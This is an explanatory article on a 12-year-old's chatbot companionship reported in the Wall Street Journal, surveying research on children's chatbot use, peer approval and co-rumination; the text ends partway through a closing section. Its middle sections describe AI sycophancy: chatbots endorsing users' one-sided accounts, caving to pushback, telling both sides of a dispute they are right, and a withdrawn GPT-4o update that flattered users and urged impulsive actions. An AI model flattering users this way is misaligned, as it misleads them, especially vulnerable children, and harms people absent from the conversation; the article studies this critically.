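# Madelyn's chatbot friendship: a 12-year-old's case in the Wall Street Journal, September 2026

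## What the mother told the Wall Street Journal

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, using a model trained on large amounts of text. People use chatbots for work and homework, and many, including children, also talk to them for company. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a survey in which University of North Carolina (UNC) researchers linked this habit to loneliness, anxiety and depression among middle schoolers (roughly ages 11 to 13). The article also included a mother's account of her daughter.

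Mileva Repasky's 12-year-old daughter, Madelyn, was lonely. She spent her daily allotment of iPad time with a chatbot that, her mother said, "understood" her and agreed with her. When friends called on FaceTime, Madelyn declined. Repasky then cut off internet access and arranged for her daughter to meet friends in person.

Those facts don't include which chatbot Madelyn used, how many weeks or months she used it, what she wrote to it or how it replied. They also don't include how she fared once the internet was off, which is probably what most parents would want to know. Any interpretation of the case therefore has to apply whether the chatbot was a well-known assistant or an obscure app, whether she used it briefly or for a long time, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

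### Kinds of chatbot and kinds of study

The missing product name matters because there are two kinds of chatbot. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are designed or marketed as friends, partners or characters. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, don't come with such a role, but a lonely user can give them one by talking to them about her day. "Chatbot companionship" here means using either kind for company.

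The line between companions and general-purpose assistants is blurry. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people and AI companions, lists Snapchat's My AI as a companion in its introduction but groups it with general-purpose assistants in its search terms. The study also gives reason not to guess which chatbot Madelyn used. Among posts that named a product, teenagers named Character.AI most often (62%, against 28% for ChatGPT), while parents named ChatGPT slightly more often than Character.AI (44% against 40%).

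Studies also differ in how much they can show about cause. In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question people once. This can show that lonely children use chatbots for company more than other children do, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, which can show what tends to come first. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not, so they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the chatbot.

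Madelyn's case is none of these. It concerns one child, and there is nobody to compare her with.

### How common this is at 12

Chatbot use is common among children Madelyn's age. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported in October on a survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, which found that nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds and nearly three-quarters of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, so much of this use is by children younger than the makers' own rules allow.

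The Common Sense Media figure counts homework help as well as company. A second survey in the same story, by the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group, comes closer to what Madelyn was doing. Of about 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This broad group presumably includes both a 15-year-old in Texas who told NPR that he had kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK, and a child who talks to a chatbot every day because she has nobody else to talk to.

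*Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, a 2026 preprint by Myers, Kouros and colleagues, compares Madelyn's age group with older students. In late 2025 they surveyed 2,458 students aged 11 to 18 on eight school campuses, 53% of those eligible. About three-quarters had used a chatbot; 62% reported using one for difficulties at school and 49.5% for social and emotional support. Students in grades six to eight used chatbots for social and emotional support more often than students in higher grades, and had a more favorable view of AI as a wellness tool.

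Myers and colleagues put the average age of first use at 12.75 years, close to Madelyn's age. But the oldest students in their sample were already about 15 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they could hardly have started at 11, and their answers raise the average. Children who are 12 now may well be starting earlier than that average.

A much larger Canadian survey found instead that using chatbots for emotional support rose with age. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 8,408 of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, about 21%, had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. The two results may not conflict. The Ontario sample includes nine-year-olds, few of whom are likely to confide in a chatbot, so the survey could show a rise with age even if use peaked at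 12 or 13 and then fell. The questions also differed, since "social and emotional support" covers more than help with feelings and relationships. Neither survey establishes whether use peaks at Madelyn's age.

These numbers seem to depend most on how the question is worded. When Myers and colleagues asked about sharing mental health concerns, their figure dropped from about half to 21%, which is also the Ontario figure. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a similar share for mental health advice, though its sample includes young adults. So a substantial minority of children near Madelyn's age have probably confided in a chatbot at some point. Presumably far fewer spend all their daily screen time that way and turn down friends' calls, but none of these figures measure that.

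### What a parent can see

All the details of the case come from Madelyn's mother, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an article about a survey on chatbots and loneliness. A reporter covering that survey has good reason to look for a lonely child whose parent noticed the chatbot and acted. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means Madelyn's story illustrates the survey and is not separate evidence for it.

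A parent who notices may also be unusual. "Parents really have no idea this is happening," Eva Telzer, a psychologist at UNC who leads several studies of young people and AI, told Fortune (2025). AJMC (2026), a managed health care publication, likewise described young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice as largely unknown to parents and clinicians. Press stories that come from parents cover only families where a parent found out, and those families may differ from others in how heavily the child used the chatbot, how badly it went or how closely someone was watching.

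Berkane and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how a parent's account differs from a child's. They collected all 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 in six parenting communities and two teenager communities on Reddit. They removed duplicates, deleted posts and the like, then searched for product names and words such as "chatbot", which left 10,780 posts. They then used a language model to pick out posts that mentioned a companion product or described someone using any AI for company, venting, emotional support, roleplay or therapy. Of the 1,628 posts that remained, 1,489 came from the teenager communities and 139 from the parenting ones.

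To compare the two groups, Berkane and colleagues drew up 20 codes, or labels, for the kinds of use, risks, benefits and parental responses that posts described. Some codes came from earlier research and others from reading the posts. Two people independently labelled a test set of 100 posts. The researchers checked a language model against the pair's agreed labels, then used it to code the whole collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the codes common enough to judge, the two people mostly scored between 0.58 and 0.94. Seven codes appeared in fewer than five of the 100 test posts, and the researchers treat the figures for those codes as illustrations only.

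| What the post describes | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI time replacing time with people, as a risk | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what is visible from outside the chat. A parent can notice hours of use at night without reading any messages, so parents raise dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Explicit messages are easy to spot when a parent scrolls through the log. But when a child complains about a fight with a friend, there is no outward sign, and the exchange looks like any other conversation. Parents often miss this use, although it is the one teenagers describe most.

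The explanation is plausible, but the data don't fully support it. Parents tend to post on a forum when something has gone wrong, and rarely to report that a chatbot cheered up their child. This alone would push the parents' figures toward risk and away from benefit. The parents' posts also cover children of any age, including toddlers. The language model's coding matched the human coders' only moderately on the emotional-support benefit (a kappa of 0.57), though a fair amount of miscoding would not erase a gap of 27% to 5%.

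Parts of Repasky's account look reliable. She sets a daily iPad allowance, so she is in a good position to know how her daughter spends it. She can see or hear when a FaceTime call goes unanswered. She also knows firsthand what she did about the internet and whom she invited.

The chatbot may be why Madelyn declined the calls, but children turn down calls for all sorts of reasons, and a parent sees only the refusal. If the calls came in on the same iPad, during the same allowance, each one she answered would have left her less time with the chatbot. It is also unclear whether her loneliness or her chatbot use came first, and each may have increased the other.

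Madelyn's mother had to infer her loneliness or hear about it from her. Berkane and colleagues found that loneliness was prominent in teenagers' posts but largely absent from parents' descriptions of their children. Parents who worried that AI was replacing people mostly meant that their child had stopped confiding in them, whereas teenagers also wrote about losing touch with friends and partners. Unlike most of those parents, Repasky noticed both the loneliness and the friends. She may be more observant than most, or the article's topic may have drawn those details out.

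The word "understood" is the hardest for a parent to confirm by observation, because it describes how the conversations felt to Madelyn. Her mother may have heard it from Madelyn, inferred it from the chats or guessed, and these sources are not equally reliable. Madelyn might also have chosen a different word. Berkane and colleagues illustrate emotional support with a post about an AI that listens to the writer but doesn't always agree. If Madelyn felt that the chatbot listened to her, a worried parent could easily take that to mean it agreed with her.

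Of everything in the story, Madelyn's mother was therefore least able to report what Madelyn got out of the conversations, which bears on what she lost when they stopped. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents can learn this only if the child describes it, and they recommend talking with children about their use over relying on monitoring. Parents in their sample most often responded by restricting use (39% of posts), followed closely by checking up on the child (37%) and talking about rules or risks (32%). Some parents blocked one app, some limited time, and a few, like Repasky, cut off access altogether.

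The agreement is easier to test than the rest. Complaints that an AI always agrees were rare on Reddit, appearing in 10 of the 139 parents' posts and 18 of the 1,489 from teenagers, too few for a reliable comparison. One of those parents described a system that "goes along with her instead of saying she's wrong". Finding out whether Madelyn's chatbot did the same would require her chat log, but researchers can measure how readily chatbots in general side with their users.

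## Why chatbots agree with the people who use them

A chatbot can leave a child feeling understood in three different ways, and only one of them involves taking her side. Suppose a 12-year-old writes that her friend Zoe had a sleepover, invited everyone but her and is trying to turn the whole group against her. A chatbot might restate this: "Zoe had the others over without you, and you think she wants them on her side." It might validate the feeling: "That sounds really lonely. Most people would be hurt." Or it might endorse her account: "Zoe is obviously turning everyone against you, and you deserve better friends." (All three replies are invented.)

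The endorsement is the only reply with a claim about Zoe, and the chatbot can't know whether that claim is true. Zoe's parents may have allowed her only four guests. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Of the three replies, only the endorsement fits that definition.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction. It scores each conversation separately on whether the chatbot's judgments follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good reply can acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't establish intent. A reply can also get the facts right but ignore the frustration, which Pulipaka and colleagues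 call the paternalism trap. Telling the girl only that she has no proof of Zoe's motives would be an example.

Other tests don't make this distinction. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that several research groups use, counts emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, so replies that most parents would welcome can raise a chatbot's score.

### From raters' choices to the chatbot's replies

Developers train a chatbot in stages. They start with a base model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune it on example conversations with good replies, and usually train it further on people's preferences between replies.

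Researchers have most often blamed sycophancy on the preference stage of training. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found the behavior in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models, not from a quirk of one product. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite the same work's finding that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

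Shapira and colleagues work out how such a preference gets into a chatbot. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, a reply that beats another in a share p of comparisons scores ln(p/(1 − p)) higher. The developers then tune the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model.

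As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chatbot can give the girl one of two replies. One endorses her account, and the other comforts her but says she can't know what Zoe meant. Raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the endorsement by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that initially gave each reply equally often would then endorse her account more than 98% of the time, and one that initially endorsed it 10% of the time would do so more than 86% of the time.

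Only 60% of raters preferred the endorsement, but because the penalty is small, the model would endorse her almost every time. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds of the endorsement would rise only 1.5-fold, so a model that started from even chances would endorse her 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. The same effect can also reduce sycophancy. If 60% of raters preferred the franker reply, then with the small penalty, the odds of the endorsement would fall 58-fold.

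Real training is messier than this, because replies differ in many ways besides agreement, developers combine several reward signals, and tuning only approximates the ideal solution. How often the tuned model endorses her also depends on how often the original did. If the original endorsed her one time in 10,000, multiplying the odds by 58 would still leave the rate below 1%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed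 with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

The rewards sometimes favoured agreeing with the user, but more often favoured correcting them. Those questions had checkable answers, though. Raters can't look up whether Zoe meant to be unkind, so they presumably have less reason to give a lower score to a reply that agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer an agreeing reply because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, and it played a part in a well-known failure.

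On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is hard to say how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

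### Agreement before preference training

Preference training is probably not the only cause, and it may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. On ELEPHANT, the base models scored between 41% and 53%. After fine-tuning on example conversations they scored between 75% and 84%, and the finished models scored between 74% and 87%. Nearly all of the rise in sycophancy therefore came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

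Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. This may understate the role of preferences, because OpenAI says people or existing models write its example replies, and either could introduce the same preference for agreement at the earlier stage of training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) clears up some of the disagreement by separating two behaviors. The researchers gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable person's. In another test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every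 version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did.

Chatbots therefore seem to learn to give in to objections during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A girl who answers a tactful reply with "you're not listening" applies the same kind of pressure.

Both groups worked with open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their method requires a copy of the model from each stage of training, so outsiders can't repeat it on a product when only the finished model is available.

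### Personas, warmth and memory

Companies also give a chatbot a persona, either through further training or through hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. Many personas use a relational style, expressing warmth and commitment in the first person ("I am here for you"), which seems to appeal to teenagers. For *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) consulted companies and child development specialists about such choices. The report lists persona, style of validation and memory among the high-stakes design features, and argues that a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion in private.

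Training chatbots to be warmer also seems to make them agree with users more, though a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer, retrained five models on them and then asked factual and medical questions. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

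Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the warm models' poorer results. Using hidden instructions to make models warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

A lonely child is likely to write sad messages and to tell only her side of a quarrel. If Ibrahim and colleagues' result for factual questions also holds for quarrels, which they didn't test, she would get the least reliable replies when she was most upset.

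There is less evidence about memory. OpenAI reported that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could make sycophancy worse if, for example, a chatbot stored a note that Zoe is mean to the girl. The note would become part of the input the next time Zoe came up, and Zoe would have no chance to correct it.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

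Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first released as a preprint in 2025. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. On average, the models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points more, or about 87% of the time.

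The rate covers only replies that took a clear position, which the typical model did in just 885 cases. Outright endorsement was therefore less common across all replies than the rate suggests.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

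The researchers tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. Those whose actions it endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on feeling in the right and on willingness to repair the relationship were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

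These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people more contrite. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and people don't always follow through. Their average age was 38, and a 12-year-old might react more or less strongly.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, and a warm, human-like style made no difference to either judgment. This is compatible with the work on warm models. Training for warmth can change what a chatbot says, but when the content stays the same, the tone seems to have little effect on what the reader concludes.

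Most studies of sycophancy reach the models through the connection that companies provide for software developers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also used the consumer websites, which are closer to what a child would see. They took 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault, plus 1,000 disputes in two versions, one from each side. They counted four things as sycophantic: validating the writer, softening criticism, accepting the writer's framing, and telling both sides of a dispute that they weren't at fault. Combined, the rates were:

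| Chatbot | Consumer website | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four, the consumer version was more sycophantic. Hidden instructions to be warm may explain this, but Klem and Peters couldn't test that. They also warn that some of what they counted as sycophancy may be proper empathy or politeness.

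Empathy doesn't explain the results as easily for disputes told from both sides. In one dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she asks whether she was wrong to go out with her coworkers. A model that tells each of them she wasn't wrong has sided with whoever was typing. DeepSeek did this in 43% of pairs on its website and 82% through developer access.

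The models had to give a verdict without any explanation, so they could not answer "it depends". A person who heard only one version might also side with whoever told it. But a chatbot also has only one girl's account of Zoe.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers counted the considerations each model gave for and against what a person was already inclined to do, and every model gave more in favor. They found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and no significant trend in either direction on two other measures, flattery and overall agreement.

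### What developers have changed

Developers now train against sycophancy. After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and the hidden instructions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back more often in relationship conversations (21%, against 15% elsewhere), and sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%). This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that trained assistants give in to objections that come without reasons.

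Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pushback. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The company tested the next model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

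That is a large improvement on a hard test. Anthropic doesn't claim the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. The grader was also a version of Claude.

Anthropic's 25% is far below the 64% that Klem and Peters found on Claude's website, but the two figures measure different things. Klem and Peters mostly used disputes in which the writer was in the wrong, and they counted softened criticism. Anthropic graded ordinary conversations for excessive praise and unwillingness to push back. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a chatbot would wrongly side with a 12-year-old.

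Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to subtract points from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, by just enough to keep agreement from rising above the original model's level. They derive the size of the penalty mathematically but haven't tested it in training. The remedy depends on someone knowing which beliefs are false, and often nobody knows whether a child's account of her friends is accurate.

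Pushing too hard against agreement also has a drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user press eight models over five messages each. The models tended to drift into agreement or, when the researchers told them to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. A lonely child might well be worse off with the cold version. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failure, so the results don't measure how common either problem is in everyday use.

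In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier Claude model changed its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A similar reply about Zoe would take the girl's hurt seriously without assuming her friend was at fault.

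If Madelyn was using a leading general-purpose assistant, it probably tended to side with her, though how much would depend on the model and what she told it. If she was using a companion app such as Character.AI, there is less evidence, because these tests deal almost entirely with general-purpose models. Either way, it would help to check whether the replies in her chat log ever raised a friend's point of view, because sycophantic replies did so significantly less often in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

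## Why a 12-year-old might seek validation from a chatbot

A chatbot's tendency to agree matters most when the child wants agreement. Validation-seeking means turning to others mainly to have one's feelings or opinions confirmed. The girl who missed the sleepover would be seeking validation if she wrote, "Zoe was horrible to me, wasn't she?" If she asked whether to say something to Zoe tomorrow, she would be seeking advice, and a reply she disliked could still be useful. If she wrote only that she felt awful, she would probably want comfort, which doesn't require deciding who was right.

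Clinicians use the term excessive reassurance-seeking for repeatedly asking whether one is safe or liked, even after people have said yes, as the relief from each answer fades. The Texas boy with the chemistry test was closer to this than to validation-seeking, though nerves before one test are hardly a clinical problem. A chatbot can keep answering in the same tone long after a friend would tire of the question.

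These motives overlap. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), a panel discussion recorded in March, Alison Lee described about 1,500 answers from young people who had used AI to process emotions or get relationship advice. Lee heads research at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection in the age of AI. Her team used AI to sort the answers and found three common uses: working through strong feelings, handling conflicts, and interpreting signals, such as whether eye contact from a crush meant anything. A teenager who asks whether he was wrong in a fight with his father might want an honest judgment or support, and he could ask in the same words either way.

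In Madelyn's case, her mother's word "understood" fits comfort as well as validation.

### Peer approval in early adolescence

According to *Audience effects on the neural correlates of relational reasoning in adolescence*, peers' approval matters more for self-esteem in adolescence than in late childhood. Between the ages of 8 and 18, fear of punishment by parents and teachers declines while fear of social judgment grows. *The developing adolescent brain* points to the move from a small primary school to a larger secondary school, where the social order is less stable. Many American children make a similar move at 11 or 12, when they start middle school.

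New mental abilities probably contribute too. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, told the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that young people become able to think about something as abstract as their reputation, and so to brood about it. A 12-year-old who misses a party can be sad about it, as a seven-year-old would be, and also lie awake wondering where she now stands with everyone who went.

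*Media use and brain development during adolescence* describes an experiment in which adolescents decided how much money to donate to a group while peers they had met gave them online likes, with more likes for larger donations. The participants then gave more, and activity rose in brain regions involved in thinking about other people. The rise in activity was larger at ages 12–13, about Madelyn's age, than at 15–16, but this doesn't establish that the younger participants cared more about the likes. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* cites research that ties sensitivity to rejection to how far puberty has progressed, which varies a lot among 12-year-olds, so age is only a rough guide.

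A girl who wants her peers' approval may turn to a chatbot because she responds to it as if it were a peer, in which case its approval could meet some of the same need. Or it may appeal to her because it isn't a peer, and nothing she tells it will get around school. Young people often give the second reason. Those Lee's team interviewed in late 2024 said that AI didn't judge them and that confiding in it had no consequences. In the Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens*, psychologist Megan Ice likewise argues that an AI "friend" who won't judge is especially enticing at an age when many worry about fitting in.

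Real friends don't approve as reliably, but they give a child things that steady agreement can't. A friend who was at the sleepover can disagree with the girl's account and tell her that Zoe's parents set the limit on guests. The two may quarrel and then have to make up. A week later the friend may need consoling, and the girl learns that somebody relies on her. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, raises the open question of what happens to young people when their friends no longer come to them for support.

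Some evidence suggests that practice at conflict matters. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has studied teenage couples for 20 years, filming them as they talk about topics like jealousy. Some deny feeling jealous, some make accusations and some talk it through. Ha told the panel that how teenagers learn to resolve conflicts, set boundaries and negotiate intimacy strongly affects their later relationships and mental health. But she observed romantic couples, typically several years older than Madelyn, and teenagers who handle conflict well may have other advantages.

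Friends don't always offer a chance to make up, either. One high school student told Lee that after an argument, her friends stopped using their group chat and started a new one without her. She then saw a post of them all together, captioned "real ones only".

### When friends agree too much

Human friends can also over-validate. In *It's there when people aren't*, Groos interviews Will Liem, a researcher who works with LGBTQ+ teenagers. One of Liem's participants, in her first relationship with a girl, asked her friends how to be a better partner. They all told her she was doing everything right, but she wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT. A young woman in Hopelab's interviews also asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong, because people around her might be biased in her favor. Both wanted something other than validation, though a chatbot that tends to side with its user may not have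 been the best place to get it.

Psychologists have studied a related habit among friends called co-rumination. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* gives the standard definition, "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship", meaning between two people. The pair go over the same problem repeatedly, speculate about it, encourage each other to continue and dwell on how bad it feels. In an example that closely resembles Zoe's sleepover, *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* describes friends who keep returning to a slight such as a missing party invitation. Co-rumination differs from over-validation, since two girls could rehash a quarrel for hours and disagree throughout, but friends who confirm each other's grievances as they rehash them are doing both.

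Co-rumination brings friends closer, but it also predicts more symptoms of depression and anxiety, both at the time and later. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* offers an explanation: when friends get used to talking mainly by repeatedly sharing unpleasant feelings, their problems seem larger and solutions seem out of reach. In *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence*, among pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, support from the friend was associated with a relative increase in symptoms over time. The researchers suggest that such pairs may co-ruminate more, but they didn't test this.

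Co-rumination isn't harmful for everyone. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a study of early adolescents, reports that social anxiety was less closely tied to depressive symptoms among those who co-ruminated more. Hopelab also cites 2026 research in which talking through problems with friends had more benefits than harms.

A chatbot could presumably take the friend's part in co-rumination, and it would never have to leave. The girl would then risk the low mood without becoming closer to any friend. None of these studies involved chatbots, though, and a chatbot could also break the cycle by turning the conversation to what she might do next. Both chatbots did this in an experiment with children around Madelyn's age.

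### Which replies adolescents prefer

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 parent-child pairs online in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. The children averaged 13 years old, half were boys, and 94% had used a chatbot. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project.

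In one conversation, the chatbot used a relational style. It told the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," and said it was proud of them and had their back whatever happened. In the other, it used what the researchers call a transparent style. It mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings, talked about what "many students" go through and used a more informational tone. Both chatbots encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt, and the conversations were about the same length, at 175 and 179 words.

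The adolescents then chose a chatbot for themselves, and the parents chose one for their child:

| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were about twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent chatbot, but more than half of parents still chose the relational one. The percentages leave out four adolescents who weren't sure and 27 who wanted neither chatbot, nearly as many as the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one. Including these 31 adolescents lowers the share who preferred the relational chatbot to about 60%.

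On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8) and more human-like (4.0 against 3.3). They also liked and trusted it more. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky, because the raw gap in helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) was larger than the gap in trust (3.95 against 3.64), which was significant.

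The conversations also differed in content. The relational chatbot told the student that their ideas "matter so much", without having heard any of them. Only the transparent chatbot offered the group's side, suggesting that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. Some adolescents may therefore have preferred validation to a second point of view, as well as warmth to distance. The transparent chatbot was also rather stiff, referring to itself as "it". A warm chatbot that was open about being a machine and offered the group's side might have been more popular than either.

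Kim and colleagues then compared the adolescents by chatbot preference. Their scales had an average of 50 in a reference population and a standard deviation of 10. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships (46.6) than those who preferred the transparent one (51.9) or liked both equally (50.7). Their peer relationships were also poorer, by about four points, but only compared with those who liked both.

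Their stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) were higher only than the transparent group's. That group had about 35 members, too few for a precise estimate. The difference in stress also generally weakened when the researchers adjusted for AI use or diagnoses. Parents rated the relationships, and the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety.

Social isolation is the most relevant measure to Madelyn's case because it is the closest to loneliness. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored somewhat higher on it, but no difference between any two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers took the scale from adult studies, which may have made the result less clear. Parents' ratings of the adolescents' depressive symptoms didn't differ significantly between groups. The study therefore gives stronger evidence linking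 a preference for relational replies to strained relationships and anxiety than to loneliness. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did, so its appeal isn't limited to girls.

All of these results are about preferences after reading. Nobody talked to either chatbot, so the study didn't measure whether relational replies comfort children, make them dependent or change how they treat their friends. Because the study was cross-sectional, it also can't show whether poor relationships cause the preference.

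### Having friends and feeling like a burden

The simplest explanation of Madelyn's habit is that she was lonely and used the chatbot for company. Some support for this comes from a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, cited by Hopelab, in which young people who felt lonely or had trouble making friends were more likely to use AI for social and emotional support.

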